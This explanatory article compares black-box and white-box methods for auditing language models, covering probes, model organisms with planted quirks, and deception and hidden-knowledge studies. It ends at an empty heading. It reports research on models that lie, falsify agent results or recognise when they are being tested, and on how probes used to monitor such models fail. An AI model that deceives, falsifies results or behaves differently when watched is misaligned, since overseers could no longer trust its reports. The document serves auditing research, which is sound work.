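# Black-box and white-box methods for auditing what a deployed AI model knows

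## What can each kind of auditor see, and what counts as knowing?

An AI audit is a systematic evaluation of an AI system against criteria that the auditor sets in advance. Audits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often aim to find out what a model knows, for example whether it can explain how to make a pathogen or whether it holds facts that its answers leave out. An auditor can work from outside, by sending the model text and reading its replies (black-box methods), or from inside, by reading and changing the numbers the model computes with (white-box methods). Most people outside the company that built the model can use only black-box methods. Researchers disagree about how much these outsiders miss, and the disagreement is hard to follow without understanding what can be seen inside a model and what it means for a model to "know" something.

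### One question on its way through a model

When someone asks a model "What is the capital of France?", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. A chat user sees most of the input, but chat products usually add hidden instructions before the question. An API customer, who sends requests from a program through the company's application programming interface, writes more of the input and so knows more of what it contains.

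The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from the positions before it, so the vector at the question mark comes to carry information about "capital" and "France". These vectors, called activations, change with every question. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Chat users and ordinary API customers see neither. Someone who holds the weights can record every activation at every layer and token. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly, overwrite activations mid-run, or train the model further.

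From the last layer's vector at the final position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logit for "Paris" is 8 higher than the logit for "Lyon", "Paris" is about 3,000 times as probable. Someone who holds the weights can see the logits for all possible tokens, while an API customer may see values for only the most likely ones. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option to return log-probabilities (the logarithm of $p$) with the reply. According to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), these cover each output token and a few likely alternatives, at that time five at most. *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, a documentation page for OpenAI's Java library, lists the number as 20.

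Software then usually draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. A chat user sees only the resulting text, so "Paris" looks the same whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.51.

Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they reply. OpenAI offers API customers this reasoning in encrypted form. Customers can send it back in a later request but cannot read it.

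### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software and security testing and adds two more. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any computation on the model but not copy it. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything about how the model was made and is used, except the model itself.

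| Access | What the auditor can see | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Question and reply | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search over prompts |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers as well, such as token probabilities or chosen activations | Depends on the numbers; with probabilities, attacks that use them as a guide |
| De facto white-box | The results of any computation, run on the developer's machines | Gradient-based attacks, study of activations, fine-tuning |
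| White-box | All activations, gradients and weights | The same, and copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, internal test results | Checks on data and method, better-aimed tests |

By these definitions, an OpenAI customer who requests log-probabilities already has slightly more than black-box access. The labels are less settled than they look in the table. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning (further training that changes the model's weights) under white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access, and Casper co-wrote both papers. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a business that runs another company's model, which has the logs,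 prompts and records of tool use but no access to the model's internals. So the phrase "grey-box audit" tells a reader little unless the auditor lists what they had access to.

### Four senses of "the model knows"

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge for language models. They switch between at least four definitions.

The simplest standard for knowing a fact is that the model's reply states it, which anyone with a chat window can check. Many studies have credited a model with knowing Germany's capital if it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". This test can mislead. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

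Knowing a fact can instead mean giving it high probability. Fierro and colleagues define a model's belief this way, as high confidence in a statement relative to the alternatives. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An auditor can also show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct and look at the probability of the token "True". Both methods require either log-probabilities or very many samples of the model's response to the same question.

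In a third sense, a model knows a fact if the fact can be read from its activations. Auditors usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations while the model's weights stay frozen. This requires access to the model's internals, and a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the fact. Activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field.

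Finally, a model may know a fact in the sense that it uses the fact elsewhere. The strictest definition that Fierro and colleagues take from philosophy requires a model to accept everything that follows from a belief and nothing that contradicts it. They ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that Messi lives in Miami. Although this is the most demanding sense of knowing, an outsider can partly test it by asking more questions. An insider can also change the features of the activations that a probe relies on and check whether the model's answer changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), altering some of those features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

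*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model knows something in one sense but not in another, and introduces a measure that puts two of these senses on one scale. The researchers collect plausible answers to a question, some correct and some wrong, and form every pair of a correct answer and a wrong one ("Paris" with "London", "the city of Paris" with "New York"). The model's knowledge of the fact, $K$, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Scores from the token probabilities measure external knowledge, and scores from a probe measure internal knowledge. The researchers call knowledge hidden when the internal figure clearly exceeds every external one.

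Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but a BMW engine has the same name. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Source of the score | Top answer | Score of "Volvo Buses" | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW (0.761) | about 0 | 3/8 |
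| Probability of "True" when asked to check it | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied (0.980) | 0.980 | 5/8 |
| Probe on the activations | Volvo Buses (0.465) | 0.465 | 8/8 |

In 1,000 attempts the model never produced "Volvo Buses", though it sometimes produced "Volvo", which also counts as correct. A chat user would conclude that Gemma does not know what a B58 is, while an API customer who asked it to check the candidates would conclude that it half knows. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. But it gives "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct, and with a cutoff of one half it would reject every answer on the list. Here the activations contain only an ordering of the candidates, which is less than most people mean by knowing a fact.

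The case also does not cover the fourth sense, because Gekhman and colleagues left related facts out of scope. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a closer example. In one setting, a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it picked wrongly, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time, against 2% by chance.

### Planting the secret first

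Auditors have no independent record of a model's concealed abilities or unintended aims, as they do of ordinary facts such as who made a bus. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, they therefore can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the method missed it. Researchers get round this by deliberately training a model to have a known flaw or secret. Such a model is called a model organism, after the laboratory animals used in biology. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023) argued for this method and described its main trade-off. If a model organism takes heavy, artificial steering to produce, it shows only that a behaviour is possible. One that develops the behaviour despite its developers' attempts to prevent it gives some evidence of how likely the behaviour is, but is much harder to obtain.

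Most organisms are near the artificial end of the range, because researchers make them by briefly training a finished model on examples of the quirk. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects audit results, using 61 organisms built from two small open models with seven training methods. The quirks were harmless, such as a preference for Italian food, and the researchers tuned the training so that the quirk showed up about equally often within each family of organisms. White-box tools still did far better on some organisms than on others. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's original training, as would happen with a real flaw, than when they added it afterwards. Success on the usual kind of organism may therefore overstate how well the tools would find real flaws.

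Other evidence suggests that organisms can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, want an organism to show the planted behaviour, keep its general ability, and produce text and activations that still look like those of the model it came from. Many organisms fail at least one of these checks. A set of 80 released organisms kept only 46.7% of the original model's score on a test of natural-looking reasoning. Across 19 of the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues studied, Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle layers into words, did better on organisms that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The sample is small and a correlation doesn't establish the cause, but a tool may do poorly on a damaged organism because of the damage.

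Szablewski and colleagues excluded organisms from their main results if another model could often guess the quirk from ordinary replies. That makes sense for ranking white-box tools against each other, but because it removes the black-box successes, the main results cannot show white-box methods beating black-box ones.

### The dispute over internal access

Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their central argument is that a model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so an auditor who can only ask questions can show that a failure exists but can almost never show that none does. The choice of questions also biases the result, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying flaw. Gradients help because they show which changes to an input push the model towards failure, which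 an auditor with only black-box access has to guess. Fine-tuning can bring out dormant abilities.

Casper and colleagues also consider an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor can question the model, which may or may not turn up cases of pandering. If a classifier cannot tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, they say, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander than a failure to find cases by questioning. But this evidence depends on the quality of the classifier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that a classifier can also fail because it is too simple. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor has learned that the activations contain the information, but still has to find out whether the model acts on it.

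Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. Knowing the training data, the training procedure or the architecture is not enough on its own, because the same one can yield models that behave quite differently. The auditor needs access to the trained model, which is what people will use, and querying it is the weakest form of that access. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having its weights to being able to inspect every part as well. Like a crash test, a black-box audit reveals few trade secrets and still works when the internal design changes. They also say that the results are bound to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the model behaves the same way under test as in use, and a model that recognises a test may not.

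Black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient, and Cen and Alur say outright that it is not enough for every purpose. The two papers disagree about who must justify further access. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test and let the claim being tested determine what further access is needed; they think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. They also observe that a developer gains by disclosing little if the law presumes that its model complies, but has a reason to disclose more if the law presumes the reverse. Casper and colleagues would increase the depth of access with the level of scrutiny wanted, and they propose to address the risk of leaks with restricted interfaces, secure rooms on the developer's premises and confidentiality rules.

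In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small classifiers as simulated auditors and varied what they could see, how many queries they got and how large they were. Access to the model's internals hardly improved estimates of how differently it treats two groups, but was necessary for catching a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance at catching this.

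Results for lie detection in four open language models fell in between. Auditors were scored on the chance that they rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. They reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations of a single layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer's activations. Access to more layers added almost nothing. But the models told these lies on instruction. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, the average score of auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, more access lowered the score. Goyal and colleagues suspect that their auditors had partly learned to spot the instruction to lie.

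Their simulated auditors could only read the model's activations. None of them fine-tuned the model or used gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, and Casper and colleagues base much of their argument on those two methods.

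## What does a probe on frozen activations prove?

Auditors with internal access most often read a model's activations with a probe. A successful probe proves that a simple formula can recover some label from the activations for texts like the ones the auditor tested. The formula may fail on other kinds of text, and the model may not use the information.

### Training a probe

An auditor who wants to detect deception with a probe first collects labeled texts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They took about 200 short factual statements, for instance about blue whales, and entered each one twice as the model's reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They labeled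 each reply by the instruction that preceded it. The two replies are identical, so the probe can't rely on their wording. The researchers also left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

The auditor then runs the model on every text and saves the activations at one layer. Since every token has its own vector, the auditor has to pick one or average over several. Natarajan and colleagues averaged, while in *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used only the final token because averaging made their deception probes worse. Either way, each text yields one vector $h$ of up to several thousand numbers.

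The probe multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$, and turns the result into a probability for each label:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training searches for the $W$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label of text $i$. The first term falls as the probe gives the correct labels more probability. The second is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty matters because $W$ has a separate weight for every activation. With 4,096 activations and only 400 texts, a probe without a penalty could fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones.

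The auditor chooses $\lambda$ and the layer by cross-validation. For each setting, they split the training texts into, say, five parts, train the probe on four and score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. They keep the setting with the best average score. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. Boxo and colleagues found that their probes did no better than chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and then got slightly worse.

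The last step is to test the probe on texts that played no part in the earlier steps. Making sure that test data are really unseen takes some care. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) trained probes to recognise how pairs of shapes in engineering drawings relate to each other. They kept all pairs from one drawing on the same side of the split between training and test data, because otherwise a probe could benefit from having seen the same drawing in training.

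Researchers usually score a detection probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots the share of deceptive texts caught against the share of honest texts wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. Goyal and colleagues used this measure for lie detection. If two deceptive texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a probe below that scores honest texts above deceptive ones more often than not.

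A probe with a high AUC can still be a poor detector, because an auditor who monitors a lot of traffic can tolerate very few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified results had an AUC of 0.979. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the runs with falsified results, and at 1% it detected 18.9%.

### Did the probe read the model or learn the task?

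The oldest doubt about probing is that a probe is itself a trained model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. The probe's accuracy would then reflect its own learning, and the auditor would learn nothing about the model.

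"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. It compares this with a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in the model corresponds to these tags, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

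| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe memorises random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity, but smaller hidden layers and well-tuned weight penalties did. Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers, since the first was 0.6 points ahead of the second on accuracy but 5.4 points behind on selectivity.

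In an example with invented numbers, an auditor wants to know whether a model's activations separate legally controlled chemicals from uncontrolled ones. The auditor has 2,000 sentences that mention 100 chemicals, and trains two probes. Probe A labels 94% of the test sentences correctly and probe B 91%. The auditor then flips a coin for each chemical, relabels every sentence to match, and trains both probes again. With these random labels, probe A reaches 90% and probe B 60%.

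$$\text{A: } 94 - 90 = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 91 - 60 = 31$$

Probe B is the better evidence, despite its lower accuracy, because probe A could have got most of its score by memorizing which name goes with which label. The comparison works only if the same chemicals appear in training and in the test. A simpler remedy, where the data allow it, is to keep 20 chemicals out of training altogether, so that memorizing names no longer helps with the real labels either.

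*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to control tasks because they give a word like "love" a single tag, even though it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task only memorises each word's tag, and the task looks nothing like real language. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but does not prove that it did.

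Control labels are still standard, but researchers now tailor them to the specific shortcut they want to rule out. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will correct an answer when transplanted into another run. Early activations succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on these shuffled labels. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

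For another baseline, the auditor keeps the labels but trains the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the probe does equally well, its accuracy on the trained model isn't due to what that model learned. *No Training Required* (2019) reports that a classifier on a random network scored 88.5% at telling subjective from objective sentences, even when the word vectors were random too, since random vectors still distinguish different words. Voita and Titov (2020) report in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that randomising every layer of ELMo above the word vectors lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%.

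Voita and Titov concluded that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure, and proposed to count the effort a probe needs to get there. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, train again on everything sent so far, and so on. A label that the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so one predicted at 0.5 costs a full bit and one predicted at 0.99 about a hundredth of a bit. With $K$ possible labels and $m$ texts in the first block, the total is

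$$L = m \log_2 K - \sum_{j > m} \log_2 q_j(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before the one that contains text $j$. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well runs up a large bill early on, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for random ones, while description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the layer of plain word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was still much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on this layer with ten different probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was never shorter for the random tags.

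The remaining answer changes the question. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. In classical information theory it contains everything the original does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To a reader who can't, it is worthless. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is allowed to use:

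$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average $-\log p$ that any predictor in the family can achieve on the labels $Y$ when given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average that any can achieve without $X$.

A model computes its activations from the text, so in the classical (Shannon) sense they can't contain more information about a label than the text does. But the model can make that information easier to extract, much as decryption does. An auditor who says that activations "encode" a fact therefore also needs to say what kind of method can extract it, and a linear probe is a deliberately weak method.

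### Decodable does not mean used

None of these baselines shows whether the model uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already found that models encode properties of language their task does not require. In controlled tests, they even encoded properties that the researchers had scattered through the data as random noise.

Liang and colleagues measured how large the gap can be. They wrote engineering drawings out as text, listing each shape with its coordinates and leaving out all notes on how the shapes relate. They then used a linear probe to classify the relation between two shapes as one of eight options, such as parallel, tangent or none. They also tested the model directly by having it complete a line that names the two shapes and taking the highest-scoring of the eight labels as its answer. They scored both methods by macro-F1, which combines how many cases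 of each relation a method finds with how often it is right when it names that relation, and averages this over the eight options. Guessing gives about 0.125.

Across eight open models, the probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers on the same 2,000 pairs per model scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B, for instance, labelled 99.8% of the pairs "coincident", while a probe on its activations scored 0.714.

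The probes passed the usual controls. Their scores exceeded those of probes trained on shuffled labels by 0.558 to 0.597, and probes on networks with random weights scored only 0.475 to 0.546. The study also illustrates usable information. On the raw coordinates, a linear classifier scored 0.372 and a much more flexible one scored 0.697, about the same as the linear probes on the activations. The input therefore already contained the relations, and the models had put them in a form that a linear probe could use.

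The models' preference for certain label words explains part of the gap. Correcting for it raised their scores to between 0.142 and 0.380. The comparison also favored the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled pairs, while the models answered without any. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 pairs raised their scores to between 0.637 and 0.699, so the low scores don't show what the models can learn to do.

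Researchers test whether a model uses some information by intervening on the activations that carry it. They can remove a component, copy activations in from another run (patching) or add a chosen vector (steering). Liang and colleagues tried to steer three models' answers from "no constraint" to "parallel" by adding the average difference between the activations for the two. At the highest strength, at most 7.0% of the answers switched, and random vectors switched about as many. For patching, they scrambled one shape in the input and then restored its clean activations at one layer. Restoring them at the fourth layer brought back the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. Because this test measured the probe's predictions, it doesn't show that the model's answers depend on those activations.

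*Decodability is Not Causality* split the activations of Gemma 2 9B into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, by their weight in a truth probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The truth probe therefore read some features the model uses, along with many it hardly uses.

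How the auditor fits the probe can decide the outcome. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, with and without a penalty on the weights. They then took a person born in, say, the 1920s and another born in the 1980s, and gave the first person's activations $a_{\text{base}}$ the second person's value along the probe's direction $v$:

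$$\Delta a = (v^\top a_{\text{source}} - v^\top a_{\text{base}})\, v$$

If the model uses that direction, its guess at the decade should move from the twenties towards the eighties. With the unpenalised probe, the guess hardly moved, and the mean squared error, counted in decades, was 13.7, the same as with no swap. The penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction the researchers had trained on the outcome of such swaps. Yet the unpenalised probe predicted birth years far more accurately on the data used to train both probes.

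The mathematics explains why. Along each principal axis of the activations, a probe of this kind gives the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the axis and the birth year, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along the axis and $n$ is the number of texts. Take, with invented numbers, an important axis with covariance 1 and variance 4, and a nearly silent one with covariance 0.0001 and variance 0.0001. Without a penalty the important axis gets a weight of 0.25 and the silent one a weight of 1, on the strength of what may be pure chance. With $\lambda/n$ at 1.25, the weights become 0.19 and 0.00008.

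A test on unseen people would have exposed the problem with the birth-year probe, whose error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. A similar test would not have exposed the problem in a small artificial model that Emneby and colleagues also studied. In that model, the unpenalised probe predicted unseen cases about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, but moving activations along the unpenalised probe's directions still had virtually no effect. The evidence covers one language model and probes that predict numbers, whereas most audit probes assign labels. The researchers also picked the penalty that made swaps work best, so an auditor who picks it by accuracy may get worse results.

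Interventions can go wrong too. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to push a model's activations towards a different answer. The researchers included a check that the method worked, but it failed, so they drew no conclusion either way. An auditor who skips such a check could easily mistake a broken intervention for proof that the model ignores the information.

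### One probe for every lie?

Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe on each of ten deception datasets, and the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. The probe trained on the honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.689 across all ten without further training. Its AUC ranged from 0.984 on a set of straightforward lies to 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set where the model knows the facts but is under pressure to misstate them.

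A probe will use anything that separates its training texts. A probe in *Rift* (2026) learned from lies about geography and then picked out lies about history and science with a perfect AUC of 1.000. But every lie in the study followed an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game rather than the lies.

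Deception probes also differ in what their labels mean. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares eight of them, notes that the training signal of some so-called deception probes is effectively that of a lie detector. The main kinds of training data are these:

| Basis of the labels | What the probe learns to separate |
|---|---|
| Truth value | True and false factual statements |
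| Instruction pair | The same statement after an honest and a deceptive instruction |
| Incentive | Stories in which a character has reason to tell the truth or to deceive |
| Follow-up question | Honest answers and lies, read after the model is asked "Did you lie?" |
| Paired replies | A truthful and a dishonest reply to the same user |

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find which choice matters most, varying the instruction pair, the set of factual statements, the layer and the way of combining tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, the layer 2.7% and the set of factual statements 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

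So the researchers wrote new pairs, including one for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The best single probe, chosen on a small held-out sample, raised the average AUC over the ten datasets by 0.032, to 0.721. Using the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. The 0.797 is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same data they report. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets with a known type of deception, the probe for that type beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases.

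In one example of a mismatch from Natarajan and colleagues, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company, and a customer asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies rated it honest. The researchers suspect that the original probe reacts to a model stepping outside its assigned role.

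They take the strong effect of the instruction pair, and the weak effect of swapping the facts, as a sign that probes pick up the intent to deceive. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives reason to suspect that probes may instead pick up the wording of the instructions. Noël studied directions meant to capture evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Each direction is the difference between the average activations under a prompt that announces a test and under one that suggests ordinary use. Noël put 36 combinations of such prompts around identical tasks. With one combination, larger models in a family of four appeared more aware of being tested (a correlation of 0.94 with size), and with another they appeared less aware (−0.82). Differences between models explained only 0.8% of the variance in the awareness score. These directions are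 simple differences between averages, not fitted probes, but they rest on the same kind of contrast between two prompts, so an auditor who tries only one pair can't tell whether a probe detects the concept or the wording.

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it was trained to detect. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on those datasets, using only the 100 main axes of the role-play activations, reached between 0.869 and 0.950. The original probe had put its weight on the wrong axes. Restricting it to between 8 and 15 well-chosen axes brought it close to the probes trained on the new datasets, but choosing those axes required labelled examples from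 the new datasets. When a language model chose the axes from descriptions instead, the probe recovered 78% of the lost performance on one dataset and 25% on another. An auditor looking for a concealed flaw has no labelled examples of it, and so can't conclude much when a probe detects nothing.

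## Do models hold facts that their answers never show?

Auditors can get as many labelled examples of ordinary facts as they like, which they can't do for concealed flaws. They can therefore train a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones and check whether it does better than the model. Gekhman and colleagues did this in *Inside-Out*, the 2025 study behind the Volvo B58 example, and concluded that three open models held more facts than they expressed. Several later studies also conclude that models store facts they fail to state, but researchers still disagree about whether an auditor needs access to the model's activations to find them.

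### Ranking the candidates

In the Volvo example, $K$ was the share of pairs in which the correct answer outscored the wrong one. For a set $A$ of correct answers, a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones and a scoring method $S$, *Inside-Out* defines it as

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}[S(a) > S(w)]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure.

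The study compares the probe with three external scores. Two appeared in the Volvo example: the probability of generating the answer, and P(True), the probability of the token "True" when the model checks the answer. The third is the length-normalised score, which takes the $n$th root of the probability of an $n$-token answer. This corrects for the bias against long answers, which arises because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

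The probe is linear and reads the activations for the question and the proposed answer together.

In an invented example, a model has to name the author of *Middlemarch*. Two candidate answers are correct, George Eliot and her real name, Mary Ann Evans, and three are wrong. Matching each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs.

| Answer | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
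|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot (correct) | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Mary Ann Evans (correct) | 0.027 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Jane Austen | 0.360 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Charlotte Brontë | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $K$ | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |

Answer probability ranks "George Eliot" above two wrong answers and "Mary Ann Evans" above only one, "Thomas Hardy", so $K$ is 3/6. If each word is one token, length normalisation takes the cube root of 0.027 for "Mary Ann Evans" and the square root of 0.040 for "Charlotte Brontë", which reverses their order and raises $K$ to 4/6. The model would answer "Jane Austen" most often, yet the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

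One such question is weak evidence, so Gekhman and colleagues average $K$ over a set of facts and require the probe's lead to be statistically significant. They report the gap as a percentage of the best external score, so if that score is 5/6 and the probe's is 6/6, the gap is 20%.

### The experiment

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represents a musician. Such answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. Each model gave its most likely answer to every question and then 1,000 more, drawn at random according to its probabilities. Another language model marked the answers. For 64% of the questions, the model's answers did not include the one in the dataset, which comes from the database Wikidata, so the researchers added it by hand.

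The probe gave a higher average $K$ than all three external scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and question type, and every difference was significant. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best external score every time. For Llama, the probe beat P(True) by much less than it beat the other two external scores. Anyone who can ask Llama to check a candidate answer and see the probabilities can therefore get much of what its answers leave out.

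For 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but when the researchers added it, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The figure is 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the added answer a probability below 1%.

These never-generated answers greatly limit what a probe can do in practice. The models' most likely answers were correct 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. With the correct answer included in the list, the probe's top-scoring answer was right 32.0% of the time. The probe could recognise many correct answers that the model almost never generates, but only if they were supplied from another source.

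### Was it a fair comparison?

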